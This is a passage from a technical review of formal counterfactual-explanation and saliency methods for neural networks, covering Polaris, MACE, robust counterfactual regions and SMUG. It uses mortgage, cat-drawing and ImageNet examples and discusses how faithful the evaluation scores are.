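Zhang and colleagues describe their method as "sound but not optimal or complete". It is sound because the final shape lies entirely inside verified regions, so every correction in it leads to the preferred class, barring rounding errors in the solver.

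Polaris isn't optimal because nothing forces its search towards the nearest answer. The gradient steps may lead to a distant correction, and from there Polaris explores only connected regions, so it could miss a closer group of successful corrections separated by rejected inputs. The limit m and the preference for large shapes can also make the answer more distant.

Polaris isn't complete, so it may return nothing even when a stable correction exists. The gradient search may find no correction, or the fitted shape may be too narrow to be stable. An "unsatisfiable" answer from a solver with a full encoding would rule out a stable correction.

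### Mortgages, theorems and cats

Zhang and colleagues tested Polaris on three networks. One predicts whether a mortgage applicant will default, another whether an automated solver can prove a theorem efficiently, and the third whether a set of lines matches a reference drawing of a cat. They ran Polaris on 100 rejected inputs for each network, using a desktop computer.

| | Mortgage | Theorem | Cat drawing |
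|---|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 1,000 | 800 | 4,096 |
| Input features | 21 | 51 | 512 |
| Features changed at once | 2, from a list of 5 | 2, from a list of 5 | up to 20 |
| Stable corrections found | 85 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Mean time per input | 1,292 seconds | 147 seconds | 781 seconds |

The average mortgage correction had a distance of 0.31, with each feature scaled to its range. That is equivalent to cutting the debt-to-income ratio alone by 19.5 percentage points or raising the interest rate alone by about 3. The average cat drawing needed two more lines.

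The change needed to get the loan varied widely between applicants. One only had to lower the loan-to-value ratio, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, by 0.0076. At the other extreme, an applicant generally had to raise their credit score by 100 points, and in some cases to above 800.

Some corrections also tended towards a higher interest rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned this from loans made at unusually low rates during the 2007–2009 mortgage crisis, many of which later defaulted. These corrections accurately describe what would change the network's decision, even though paying more interest doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay.

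The mortgage network was also a poor predictor of default. Zhang and colleagues trained it to be cautious, and it flagged 90% of the applicants who defaulted (its recall), but only 6% of the applicants it flagged went on to default (its precision). Polaris explains only rejections, so most of its mortgage corrections probably tell applicants how to get approved by a model that wrongly rejected them.

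### What limits the size of the problem?

Solving the linear programs took little of the time. For the mortgage network, the Python interface took about 60 milliseconds to build each program, and Gurobi typically took about 1 millisecond to solve it. For the much larger drawing network, solving took around 7 milliseconds. Better software could make Polaris considerably faster.

The number of regions is a more basic limit. Zhang and colleagues varied m for four mortgage applications, allowing only the debt-to-income ratio and interest rate to change. The table shows how many regions Polaris explored, with times in seconds in brackets.

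| Limit m | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 (102) | 100 (191) | 100 (141) | 100 (118) |
| 500 | 88 (100) | 205 (374) | 214 (288) | 500 (517) |
| 1,000 | 88 (100) | 205 (375) | 214 (290) | 1,000 (1,115) |
| 2,000 | 88 (101) | 205 (375) | 214 (291) | 1,325 (1,655) |

Three of the inputs had fewer than 500 connected regions, and the fourth had 1,325. For the fourth, going from 500 to 1,325 regions more than tripled the time but increased the volume of the correction by only about 60%, from 6.9 to 11.2.

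These counts are far below the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ switch patterns that a network with 1,000 neurons could have, probably because only two features could change. On a plane, each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, and the 200 first-layer lines can create at most 20,101 pieces. Later layers divide these further, but most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns never occur on the plane.

The pseudocode also tests every neuron from every region. For the first input, that would require about 88,000 linear programs, or roughly 90 minutes at 61 milliseconds each. The actual run took less than two minutes, so the implementation presumably avoids most of these tests.

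The number of feature combinations is the other main reason the search is slow. Five adjustable features give ten pairs, but all 21 mortgage features would give 210, raising the average time from about 20 minutes to more than seven hours at the same rate per pair. For the drawings, there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 features out of 512, so Zhang and colleagues used a separate sketch-completion network to suggest which features to change. This makes the search feasible, but another combination might have a closer correction.

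Searching only a single linear region may not find a useful correction on a large network, though it would avoid much of this work. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports trying this on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A linear program calculated how to change an image's class, for example from golden retriever to tiger cat, assuming that the network's current linear formula applied everywhere. None of the 54 attempts worked, because the formula stopped being valid before the image reached the calculated answer. The detailed records of the runs no longer exist, so the count is hard to check. Polaris wouldn't return these false answers, because its inequalities limit each search to the region where the formula is valid. But it would still have to find a successful correction and then explore what could be a huge number of regions around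 it.

### Asking an SMT solver for the nearest point

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, took the opposite approach. Their tool, MACE, searches for the nearest counterfactual, a changed input that gets a different prediction, and proves that none is much closer. It writes the whole network as a formula, adds a limit on the distance from the original input and uses Z3 to check whether any counterfactual satisfies both. MACE lowers the limit if one does and raises it if none does.

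In the three-input network, suppose the search starts with a range of 0 to 1. The first query looks for a counterfactual with a total change of at most 0.5 and finds one at x3 = 0.5. The next two queries lower the limit to 0.25 and then raise it to 0.375, and neither finds a counterfactual. After ten queries, MACE has a counterfactual at distance 0.5 and a proof that none exists within about 0.499. Reducing the gap a hundredfold takes about seven more queries.

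Users can add formulas that make the answer more realistic, for instance by forbidding changes to someone's sex or decreases in their age. MACE can also use distances that count how many features change or measure only the largest change.

MACE proves that its answer is almost the nearest, but that answer is a single point, often right next to the decision boundary. Karimi and colleagues note that an explanation suggesting a few dollars would change a loan decision could undermine trust, though they attribute this to the classifier, not to MACE. Polaris gives the applicant a range of values, but it does not prove that this range is almost the nearest.

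The proof is slow. Karimi and colleagues say MACE took between one minute and three hours per input on networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, but their table includes longer times. On the Adult income dataset, which has 51 inputs after encoding, one average was 44,470 seconds, or more than 12 hours. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with seven inputs after encoding, the slowest average was 257 seconds. Both networks had 20 hidden neurons, which is further evidence that the number of inputs can affect the running time as much as the number of neurons.

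### Replacing the solver

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to keep MACE's guarantee while reducing the search. They start with inputs very close to the original and double the distance until they find a counterfactual, then narrow the final interval. Starting small helps because many neurons can't switch within a small neighbourhood, so the solver can settle them without splitting into cases, as Reluplex does.

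Finding these neurons requires limits on every total. Bound propagation calculates them quickly by passing guaranteed limits from layer to layer. The simplest version treats neurons independently, so its limits soon become loose. For example, let two inputs lie between −1 and 2, with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = −x1 − x2. The sum z1 + z2 is always zero, but this method only limits it to between −6 and 6 because it ignores how the two neurons are connected. Mohammadi and colleagues get tighter limits by solving linear programs that keep track of such connections and replace each ReLU with a slightly looser linear description.

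They tested three ways to use these limits. One gives Z3 a formula with the settled neurons simplified. The other two use mixed-integer programming with Gurobi, either to search one range of distances at a time or to minimise the distance directly. On networks with two layers of ten neurons, all three found counterfactuals at distances similar to MACE's, and did so significantly faster. In some settings, only the Gurobi versions could finish. The runtime comparison left out inputs on which any method failed to finish, so it probably understates how slow the Z3 versions can be.

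On larger networks, the SMT methods quickly reached their limits. The Gurobi versions continued to work, but rounding errors began to weaken their guarantee. In theory, these methods should find a counterfactual for every input, but in tests on increasingly deep COMPAS networks, direct minimisation succeeded on 99.1% of inputs on average and the range-by-range search on 93.7%. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that numerical errors could lead to answers further from the input than necessary, even though the encoding is mathematically exact.

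### Leaving room for error

In *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023), Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues look for the nearest point whose whole neighbourhood, usually a box, gets the preferred class. Zhang and colleagues defined essentially the same problem but did not solve it optimally.

The method alternates between two problems. The first is to find the nearest point that avoids every failure found so far, and the second is to search that point's neighbourhood for the worst new failure. In the example where only x3 may change and the margin is 0.05, solving the first problem initially gives 0.5. Solving the second shows that 0.55 returns the class to A, so the point moves to 0.45. No failures remain there, so the applicant can choose any value from 0.40 to 0.50.

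Maragno and colleagues rely on a 2009 theorem by Mutapcic and Boyd, which guarantees that this process ends after a finite number of rounds if the inputs are bounded and the classifier's output can't change arbitrarily fast. The result may fall short of the decision threshold by a chosen tolerance. Both problems include the entire network, so solving them still requires a search through switch patterns.

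This margin protects against small changes to the input, but not against changes to the network. A lender might retrain its model while an applicant is reducing their debt. Maragno and colleagues show that the two kinds of protection differ, using a classifier that accepts inputs with x2 ≥ 1. The numbers in their published example don't quite work, so the ones here are slightly adjusted. An applicant with x1 = 20 who raises x2 to 1.1 has a margin of 0.1. If retraining changes the rule to x2 − 0.01x1 ≥ 1, the applicant needs an x2 of at least 1.2 and is rejected.

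The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that use mixed-integer programming to keep a counterfactual valid across a specified range of model parameters, and others that give only a probability that it will survive retraining. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) considers many plausible versions of a model at once and derives a guarantee for changes up to a given size. This guarantee helps an applicant only if the lender's next model stays within that limit.

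Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, return to proofs about a fixed model. They separate the features into those that must change, those that must stay the same and those that can take any value. In the three-input network, for example, setting x3 to 0 and keeping x2 at 1 prevents class A whatever x1 is. Their method first finds a minimal set of features to change and new values for them that change the prediction. It then checks which other features can take any value without undoing the new prediction, which amounts to finding a sufficient region for the changed input.

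They tested this on 3,755 predictions from networks with 24 hidden neurons and between 7 and 60 inputs. Gurobi took 0.31 seconds on average and at most 28 seconds. That is far faster than MACE on a network of similar size, but the method doesn't minimise distance, so it solves a different and probably easier problem. The median number of features changed was only one, but the median number that had to stay the same was 17. Someone whose circumstances are likely to shift over several months may find it difficult to keep that many features fixed.

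## How do Sahoo et al. (2020) make the search feasible for an ImageNet network?

After Z3 failed on most of the digit images when given the whole network, Sahoo and colleagues encoded only the first layer for the solver. Their method, SMUG (Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients), first estimates which neurons in that layer matter most to the prediction. The solver then looks for the smallest mask that keeps those neurons active. The deeper layers affect only which neurons SMUG picks.

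This made it possible to compute masks for Inception-v1, a 22-layer network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Its first layer alone has 802,816 neurons (64 filters applied at 112 × 112 positions). Sahoo and colleagues say that SMT methods at the time could usually handle at most about 5,000.

### Scoring the first layer

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. On its own it can be a poor guide to importance, because a network that is already 99.9% sure of its answer may barely react to small changes in the features it relied on. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input:

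IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the score of the predicted class, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced values of α. The results, called attributions, add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline.

In the three-input network, the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) sets every feature to α. The total of h1 is 2α − 2α, which is always zero, so h1 contributes nothing. The other neuron, h2, outputs max(0, 2α − 1) and is on for only the second half of the path. So x2 and x3 each get an attribution of 0.5, and x1 gets zero. These attributions add up to 1, which equals the rise in the score from −0.5 to 0.5.

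As with masks, a black pixel always gets zero attribution under a black baseline, because its factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. Sahoo and colleagues illustrate this with an image whose attributions look different under a black baseline and a white one.

SMUG applies the formula one layer further in. It treats the first layer's outputs, h, as the input, and the rest of the network, G, as the function to explain:

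Aⱼ = hⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂G(αh)/∂hⱼ dα

The baseline is still zero, but for a ReLU neuron zero naturally means that the neuron is off. SMUG keeps the k neurons with the highest positive attributions. A neuron that is off on the original image has hⱼ = 0 and therefore an attribution of zero, so SMUG never selects it.

The later steps do not depend on this particular ranking. The tests Google Research published with the code also cover rankings by plain gradients and by the size of the activations.

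### From selected neurons to a mask

Each selected neuron j gives the solver one constraint:

Σᵢ WⱼᵢXᵢMᵢ + bⱼ > γhⱼ

The left side is the neuron's total on the masked image, and hⱼ is its output on the original image. The number γ (gamma) is the fraction of the original output that the mask must preserve. At γ = 0.9, the neuron must keep more than 90% of its output, while at γ = 0 its total only has to be above zero. The solver minimises ΣMᵢ subject to these k constraints, with each mask entry equal to 0 or 1.

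If γ is below 1, keeping the whole image satisfies every constraint, so the solver should never return "unsatisfiable", just as with the full encoding.

The mask shows which pixels to keep but does not rank them. SMUG ranks them with the attributions it has already calculated:

Sᵢ = Mᵢ × (sum of Aⱼ over the selected neurons that pixel i feeds)

Sahoo and colleagues also define SMUG-base, which skips the solver and scores every pixel that feeds a selected neuron. Google Research's example notebook, *image_saliency.ipynb*, multiplies the SMUG-base map by the mask to get the final SMUG map, so the solver decides which of the highlighted pixels to delete.

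When the solver succeeds, it has proved that no smaller mask keeps the selected neurons above their thresholds. The proof doesn't cover the prediction, because the constraints don't include the class scores. A user can still check the class afterwards, since the program that Google Research tested also returns the network's scores for the masked image and for the image with the mask inverted.

### The three-input network again

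For the input (1, 1, 1), h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. The rest of the network is simply h1 + h2 − 0.5, so both gradients are 1 everywhere and the attributions are:

- A1 = 0 × 1 = 0
- A2 = 1 × 1 = 1

SMUG selects h2. With γ = 0, the solver only has to minimise M1 + M2 + M3 subject to M2 + M3 − 1 > 0. Satisfying the constraint requires both x2 and x3, and adding x1 would only make the mask larger. SMUG returns {x2, x3} and gives each feature a score of 1. Any other γ below 1 gives the same answer, because the left side of the constraint can only be −1, 0 or 1.

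The full encoding instead returned {x1}, which reaches class A by turning on h1. Turning on h1 doesn't help satisfy SMUG's constraint, which only requires h2 to reach a threshold. SMUG's mask has one more feature than {x1}, but it consists of the features that actually produced the score.

### The settings for ImageNet

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. To reduce the number of unknowns, Sahoo and colleagues divide the image into 4 × 4 blocks and give each block one mask variable, which leaves 56 × 56 = 3,136 variables. Each variable covers the red, green and blue values of 16 pixels, so the solver keeps or blanks 48 numbers at once. They set k to 3,000, less than 0.4% of the first layer, and γ to 0.

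Inception-v1's first layer is convolutional, so each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, its receptive field. These patches are 7 × 7 pixels and start at every other pixel. Depending on its position, a patch overlaps two or three blocks horizontally and two or three vertically, so each neuron's constraint involves 4, 6 or 9 of the 3,136 mask variables.

Sahoo and colleagues applied the same method to a network that predicts ratings from the text of beer reviews. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and one mask variable multiplies the whole list, so each variable determines whether a word is kept or dropped.

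The public code gives somewhat different results on photographs from those in the paper. Sahoo and colleagues explain that the notebook's Inception-v1 uses batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each neuron's total before the ReLU, and that their own version did not. The notebook gives the program the first layer's weights but not this shift. At γ = 0, its constraints therefore seem to keep the total positive before the shift, which isn't quite the same as keeping the neuron on.

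Sahoo and colleagues also claim that SMUG overcomes the problem of choosing a baseline for Integrated Gradients. That is fair for the ranking of neurons, but the mask still replaces pixels with zero, and the colour that zero represents depends on the network's input range. In Google Research's notebook, pixel values run from 0 to 1 for Inception-v1 and from −1 to 1 for Inception-v3, so the same program turns masked pixels black for one network and mid-grey for the other.

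### Five constraints worked by hand

In an appendix, Sahoo and colleagues print the constraints for one ImageNet image with k = 5 and γ = 0. With only five neurons, one can find the smallest mask without a solver. The masks, counts and percentages below are hand calculations from the printed coefficients and don't appear in the paper.

Call the neurons N1 to N5, in the order of the appendix. N4 takes input from six blocks. The grid below gives each block's coefficient, the amount that the block adds to N4's total if the mask keeps it. The row and column numbers are those of the block's top-left pixel.

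| | Column 80 | Column 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 76 | −20.87 | 8.40 |
| Row 80 | −122.72 | 929.71 |
| Row 84 | 85.52 | 138.99 |

The neuron's total is the sum of the kept blocks' coefficients and a constant, −0.01. When the mask keeps every block, the total is 1,019.02, N4's original activation.

At γ = 0, the total only has to be positive. Four of the six blocks have positive coefficients, and any one of them is enough. At γ = 0.9, the total has to exceed 917.12, and only the block at row 80, column 84 is enough alone, with a total of 929.70.

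N3 and N5 behave differently at γ = 0 because their constants are positive. If the mask removes every block, the total is 0.21 for N3 and 0.12 for N5. Both neurons are still on, so neither needs any part of the image.

The table gives the fewest blocks that each neuron needs, with the number of ways to choose them in brackets.

| Neuron | Blocks read | Constant | Original activation | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
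|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 9 | −0.58 | 539.92 | 1 (5) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| N2 | 9 | −0.36 | 613.52 | 1 (6) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| N3 | 6 | 0.21 | 1,546.61 | 0 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| N4 | 6 | −0.01 | 1,019.02 | 1 (4) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| N5 | 6 | 0.12 | 1,708.31 | 0 (1) | 2 (3) | 3 (1) |
| All five | 36 | | | 3 (120) | 6 (3) | 7 (1) |

No block appears in more than one of the constraints as printed, so the smallest mask at γ = 0 has three blocks, and there are 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 such masks. At γ = 0.9, the smallest mask has seven blocks and is unique.

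The printed block positions for N2 can't all be right. In the other four constraints, every row and column number is a multiple of four, as a 4 × 4 grid requires, and the blocks are adjacent. N2's positions include (120,150), (142,144) and (121,165), which don't fit the grid and are much too far apart for a 7 × 7 patch. The coefficients look plausible, and a 7 × 7 patch could overlap nine blocks. The calculation above assumes that N2's blocks are separate from the other neurons' blocks. If the true positions overlapped those of N1 or N4, one block might count for two neurons, and the minimum at γ = 0 could fall to two.

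### What a tie means for the explanation

The 120 masks are equally good by the solver's only criterion, the number of blocks, but preserve very different amounts of the original activity. For N1, the solver could keep the block that contributes 639.97 or the one that contributes 4.88, and the constraints don't favour the stronger one. Keeping the weaker block leaves N1 with a total of 4.30, or 0.8% of its original activation.

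The final scores don't distinguish the two either. A kept pixel's score depends on the attributions of the neurons it feeds, not on how much it contributes to them. If N1 is the only selected neuron involved, kept pixels inside its patch would get the same score whether they came from its strongest or weakest blocks.

All of N1's alternatives lie within a square of 12 × 12 pixels, so on a full photograph the highlighted spot would hardly move. The choice among them may not matter to someone using SMUG to see roughly which part of an image a network relied on. But a block's presence in the mask doesn't show that it is necessary.

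Google Research's code can search for alternative masks. After the solver returns a mask, the program adds a constraint that rules out that exact mask, so the next call has to return a different one. The notebook uses only the first mask. Listing all the masks tied for smallest could take a very long time with 3,000 neurons, but a user can test a single block with less computation by forcing its variable to zero and solving again. If the smallest possible mask gets larger, every minimum mask contains that block.

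The missing blocks for N3 and N5 are a more serious problem. These two neurons have the highest original activations of the five, yet a three-block mask can leave out all of their inputs. Their totals then fall to about a ten-thousandth of their original values and still satisfy the constraints. The problem extends beyond these two neurons because, in a convolutional layer, every neuron that uses the same filter has the same constant. If that constant is positive, then at γ = 0 all of the filter's neurons satisfy their constraints even when the mask keeps none of their inputs. Their constraints can matter only if the mask keeps blocks that lower their totals.

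A slightly higher γ would fix this. At γ = 0.01, each of the five neurons needs exactly one block, so the minimum rises to five. The number of tied masks also rises, from 120 to 864, because several blocks would now work for N3 and for N5.

Even a high γ doesn't keep a neuron's activation close to its value on the original image, because the constraint sets a lower limit but no upper one. The seven-block mask at γ = 0.9 keeps only one of N3's blocks, which contributes 2,925.38, and removes others that lowered the total, so N3's activation rises to almost twice its original value.

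### The effects of k and gamma

Sahoo and colleagues tested k at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, and γ at 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Larger values of k gave larger masks and longer solving times. Smaller values of γ gave smaller masks but took longer to solve.

The effects on mask size follow from the method, at least when the solver finds a true minimum. Going from the top 500 neurons to the top 1,000 adds constraints without removing any, so every mask that works for 1,000 neurons also works for 500, and the smallest mask can't shrink. Lowering γ relaxes every constraint, so the smallest mask can't grow. These results help check that the program works, but they aren't evidence about which setting gives the better explanation.

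The solving times are less predictable, because extra constraints often add work but can also reduce it by leaving the solver fewer options. Searches probably take longer at low γ because there are more options. In the worked example, each neuron has only one smallest set at γ = 0.9, whereas at γ = 0 most of the neurons that need a block have several to choose from. With thousands of overlapping neurons, the solver would have to compare many combinations of these choices before it could prove that none gives a smaller mask. The ImageNet experiments use γ = 0, which gives the sparsest masks but the slowest searches of the three settings.

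### Why this problem is easier

The ImageNet search has 2³¹³⁶ possible block masks, or about 10⁹⁴⁴, compared with about 10²³⁶ masks for the digit-image problem that Z3 could not solve. But the ImageNet constraints are much simpler.

The constraints contain no ReLU cases to split. Every selected neuron was on for the original image, and its constraint requires a positive total on the masked image too, so the solver never has to consider the case where the neuron is off. The neurons that SMUG doesn't select can switch either way, but the constraints don't include them. In Google Research's code, the function that encodes a full network wraps each ReLU in an if-then-else expression, while the function that encodes a convolution only multiplies and adds.

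All the constraints are also linear, and the problem does not include the sigmoid or softmax at the end of the network. Calculating the attributions takes more computation in a deeper network, but only a series of ordinary gradient calculations. The extra depth does not add to the solver's work if the first layer, k and the blocks stay the same.

The small receptive fields also help. In the digit network, each of the 32 hidden neurons depends on all 784 pixels, so changing one mask entry could affect every neuron. In Inception-v1, a neuron depends on at most nine blocks. The five constraints in the appendix involve 36 blocks, which could form about 69 billion masks. But because the neurons share no blocks, a solver can treat each constraint separately and check only 512 masks each for N1 and N2 and 64 for each of the others, or 1,216 in total.

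The constraints won't separate as cleanly with 3,000 neurons. If the neurons' patches were spread evenly over the image, each block would appear in about six constraints. Neurons that matter to a prediction probably cluster around the object, so blocks there would appear in more. These overlaps can make the mask smaller, since one block can satisfy several neurons, but they also link the constraints, and a block that raises one neuron's total may lower its neighbour's.

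The solver still has to choose 0 or 1 for every block, which can be hard on its own. If each neuron needed at least one block from its list, finding the fewest blocks that satisfy every neuron would be the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard in general. SMUG removes the difficulty that comes from the network's switches and depth, but the solver still isn't guaranteed to finish quickly.

The time also depends on the solver's search strategy. Sahoo and colleagues advise users to stay with Z3 4.8.8 because they saw performance problems with later releases. The notebook sets a timeout of 3,600, presumably in seconds. Since the constraints are linear and the mask entries are whole numbers, a mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi could solve almost the same problem, with a small tolerance in place of the strict inequalities.

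## Do the regions found by Sahoo et al. show what the network relied on?

The solver's proof doesn't show whether the neurons that SMUG selects, and the pixels that feed them, account for the prediction. Sahoo et al. examined this experimentally by comparing SMUG with other explanation methods on 3,304 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, and on beer reviews.

### Scoring an explanation by its crop

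For the photographs they used the LSC score, which Dabkowski and Gal introduced in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017). To calculate it, one picks a cut-off, keeps every pixel whose importance is above it and draws the smallest rectangle that contains all of them. The network then classifies the part of the photograph inside the rectangle, stretched to the usual input size. If a is the rectangle's share of the image and c is the network's confidence in the class, then

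LSC = log(a) − log(c)

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a crop that covers a quarter of the image and gets a confidence of 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.17, while the whole image at a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.11. Dabkowski and Gal treat any crop below 5% of the image as 5%, so the lowest possible score is about −3.0. Sahoo and colleagues try several cut-offs for each map and keep the best result.

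The score is the logarithm of a/c, so we can convert a median score back into a crop size if we assume full confidence. The last column of the table lists these sizes.

| Method | Median LSC | Equivalent crop at full confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SMUG | −1.26 | 28% of the image |
| SMUG-base (no solver) | −1.23 | 29% |
| Grad-CAM | −1.10 | 33% |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.29 | 75% |

Among the methods from outside the project, Grad-CAM, a widely used method that draws a coarse heat map from one of the network's later layers, came closest to SMUG. SMUG had the best score on 40.9% of the images and Grad-CAM on 37.8%, a difference of about 100 images. Chance would typically produce about half that gap between two equally good methods, so SMUG's lead is probably real but small.

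The paper's text gives −0.34 as the median for Integrated Gradients, but its results table lists that value for the ground truth, presumably the boxes that people drew around the labelled objects. If so, SMUG scored much better than the human boxes, which suggests that the score measures something other than how well a method finds the object.

### What the solver adds

Almost all of SMUG's advantage over Integrated Gradients comes from moving the attributions to the first layer. SMUG-base, which does this without using the solver, improves the median from −0.29 to −1.23. Adding the solver improves it only to −1.26.

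The solver makes the highlighted area much smaller. SMUG's masks cover 17.7% of the image, compared with 43.3% for SMUG-base. Sahoo et al. report that the solver removes 66% of the pixels, but these two figures imply about 59%. Both could be right if the 66% is an average of the reductions on individual images.

Sahoo and colleagues point out that LSC doesn't improve when the mask fills less of the rectangle, because it measures the size of the rectangle, not of the mask. If the solver deletes half the blocks inside the rectangle but leaves one at each edge, the crop stays the same. The crop also restores the deleted pixels before it is passed to the network. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether the pixels the solver kept would be enough without the ones it removed.

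Using rectangles may also put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage. It scores every pixel separately, so one stray pixel near a corner can stretch the crop across most of the photograph. Trying several cut-offs helps, but part of the gap between −0.29 and −1.23 could come from the shape of the maps rather than how well they reflect the network.

### A brute-force box and two cats

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the score's weaknesses and built a method, OptBox, to exploit them. OptBox divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid, crops it to each of the 3,025 possible rectangles of grid cells, and returns the crop with the best LSC. It uses no gradients and has no access to the network's hidden layers, yet its median LSC of −2.27 is far better than SMUG's.

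They illustrate the problem with a picture of a large cat and a small cat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crop around both cats covers 80% of the image and gives a confidence of 0.95, while a crop around only the small cat covers 8% and gives a confidence of 0.7. The first crop scores −0.17 and the second −2.17, where lower is better. A method can therefore get a much better score by ignoring one cat, even if the network used both.

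*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) similarly objects that the score penalises a map of a whole dog compared with a map of its face, since the face is enough for the classifier. It proposes measuring how much of a map's total importance falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. This avoids penalising the whole-dog map, but it tests agreement with people, so an accurate map would score badly if the network recognised dogs by their leads.

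Sahoo and colleagues conclude that OptBox isn't faithful to the model. This is fair if an explanation should show everything the network used. If it should show only the smallest region that is enough for the prediction, a box around one cat is a good answer, and a solver searching for the smallest mask that preserves the class would probably also leave out one of the cats. SMUG tries to keep thousands of active neurons on, and some of them presumably respond to each cat, which would explain why it marks both. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that whether an explanation should be judged faithful depends on what it claims about the model. SMUG was meant to solve the minimal-mask problem, but it tries to preserve the activity behind a prediction, so its masks make a different claim about the model than a minimal mask would.

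### Beer reviews

For the beer-review network, Sahoo and colleagues show one review four times, highlighted by SMUG, SMUG-base, Integrated Gradients and a method called sufficient input subsets. They underline the words a person had picked out as the reason for the rating. The reader can compare the highlights, but there is no score. LSC has no obvious equivalent here, because it involves cropping the input to a rectangle and stretching it, which can't be done with text.

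Counting how many underlined words each method finds would probably not be useful. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) gave a beer-review network only the sentences that human annotators had marked, and these often didn't contain enough to preserve the network's decision. The network based many of its decisions on other parts of the text, so a method that matched the annotators would have described those decisions wrongly.

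The same paper introduced sufficient input subsets, a method that does check the network's output. It replaces features with their average values one at a time, always choosing the feature whose replacement lowers the confidence least. Once it has replaced every feature, it restores them in reverse order until the confidence is back above a chosen threshold. Dropping any single feature from the restored subset would put the confidence back below the threshold, but a smaller sufficient subset may exist. The method then masks the subset it found and repeats the search on the remaining features. In the two-cats picture, this could find each cat as a separate piece of evidence.

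Carter and colleagues also used this approach to test Integrated Gradients on the reviews. When they chose words by Integrated Gradients score and kept as many as in their own subsets, the network's confidence often fell well below the threshold. When they added more words in score order until the confidence recovered, the selections were significantly longer than their own subsets. Sahoo and colleagues could have tested SMUG's word masks the same way, but they object to this kind of test on principle.

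### The mask can change the prediction

Checking the output matters because SMUG's constraints leave out the final class and most of the first layer. A neuron that the mask switches on may count against the predicted class.

A small change to the three-input network is enough to produce this failure:

- h1 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- h2 = max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)
- score = h2 − h1 − 0.5

At (1, 1, 1), h1 is 0, h2 is 1 and the score is 0.5, so the network predicts class A. SMUG selects h2, the only active neuron, and returns {x2, x3} as the smallest mask that keeps it on. But setting x1 to 0 turns h1 on, so the masked input (0, 1, 1) scores −0.5 and the network no longer predicts A. The solver's proof is still correct because h2 keeps its full value.

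SMUG selects 3,000 of Inception-v1's first-layer neurons and leaves out almost 800,000, so this could easily happen. The LSC results don't measure how often it does, because the crops restore the blanked pixels inside the rectangle.

### Would checking the class help?

Sahoo and colleagues argue that testing a region by blanking out the rest of the image would mislead, because a mostly blank image is unlike the training data. Whether the predicted class changed wouldn't show whether the remaining pixels were the real evidence. They present the thresholds on first-layer neurons as a way to avoid this problem.

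Later work supports their worry. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out parts of an image pushes predictions towards unrelated classes and interferes with the network's use of the remaining parts. This effect made explanations from LIME, a popular method that works by removing image regions, indistinguishable from random ones.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied two standard tests that rely on such images. Deletion replaces pixels with baseline values, starting with the supposedly most important, and measures how fast the class score falls. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of baseline values and restores the most important pixels first. Across more than 15 explanation methods and over 2,000 ImageNet images, Deletion ranked the methods differently depending on the baseline. Insertion's ranking was steadier,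 but 80% of its score came from images far from the network's training data. None of the baselines they tested removed the information in a region while keeping the image reasonably normal. With most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the whole image was baseline.

They show that even for a purely linear model, the best ranking depends on how the Deletion test changes the pixels. Integrated Gradients gives the best possible ranking if the test sets pixels to zero, while plain gradients do if it adds uniform noise. The model is the same in both cases, so a test with a zero baseline partly measures whether the explanation method also uses a zero baseline.

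All this is a good reason to distrust the network's output on a masked image, but it doesn't make SMUG's thresholds a substitute. SMUG also calculates its neurons' totals on the masked image. It doesn't run the deeper layers on that image, but the mask explains the prediction only if those layers would respond to the surviving activity much as they did before masking, so the same uncertainty remains.

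Other ways of removing pixels are less disruptive. Balasubramanian (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, adjusts the masking and padding at every layer so that the network uses only the visible regions. A ResNet-50 network with this method still classified more than 70% of ImageNet images correctly when up to half of the input was removed in random 16 × 16 patches. SMUG's masks remove about 82% of the image, so this result doesn't fully cover them. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, can skip the removed patches, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* finds that this greatly reduces the bias.

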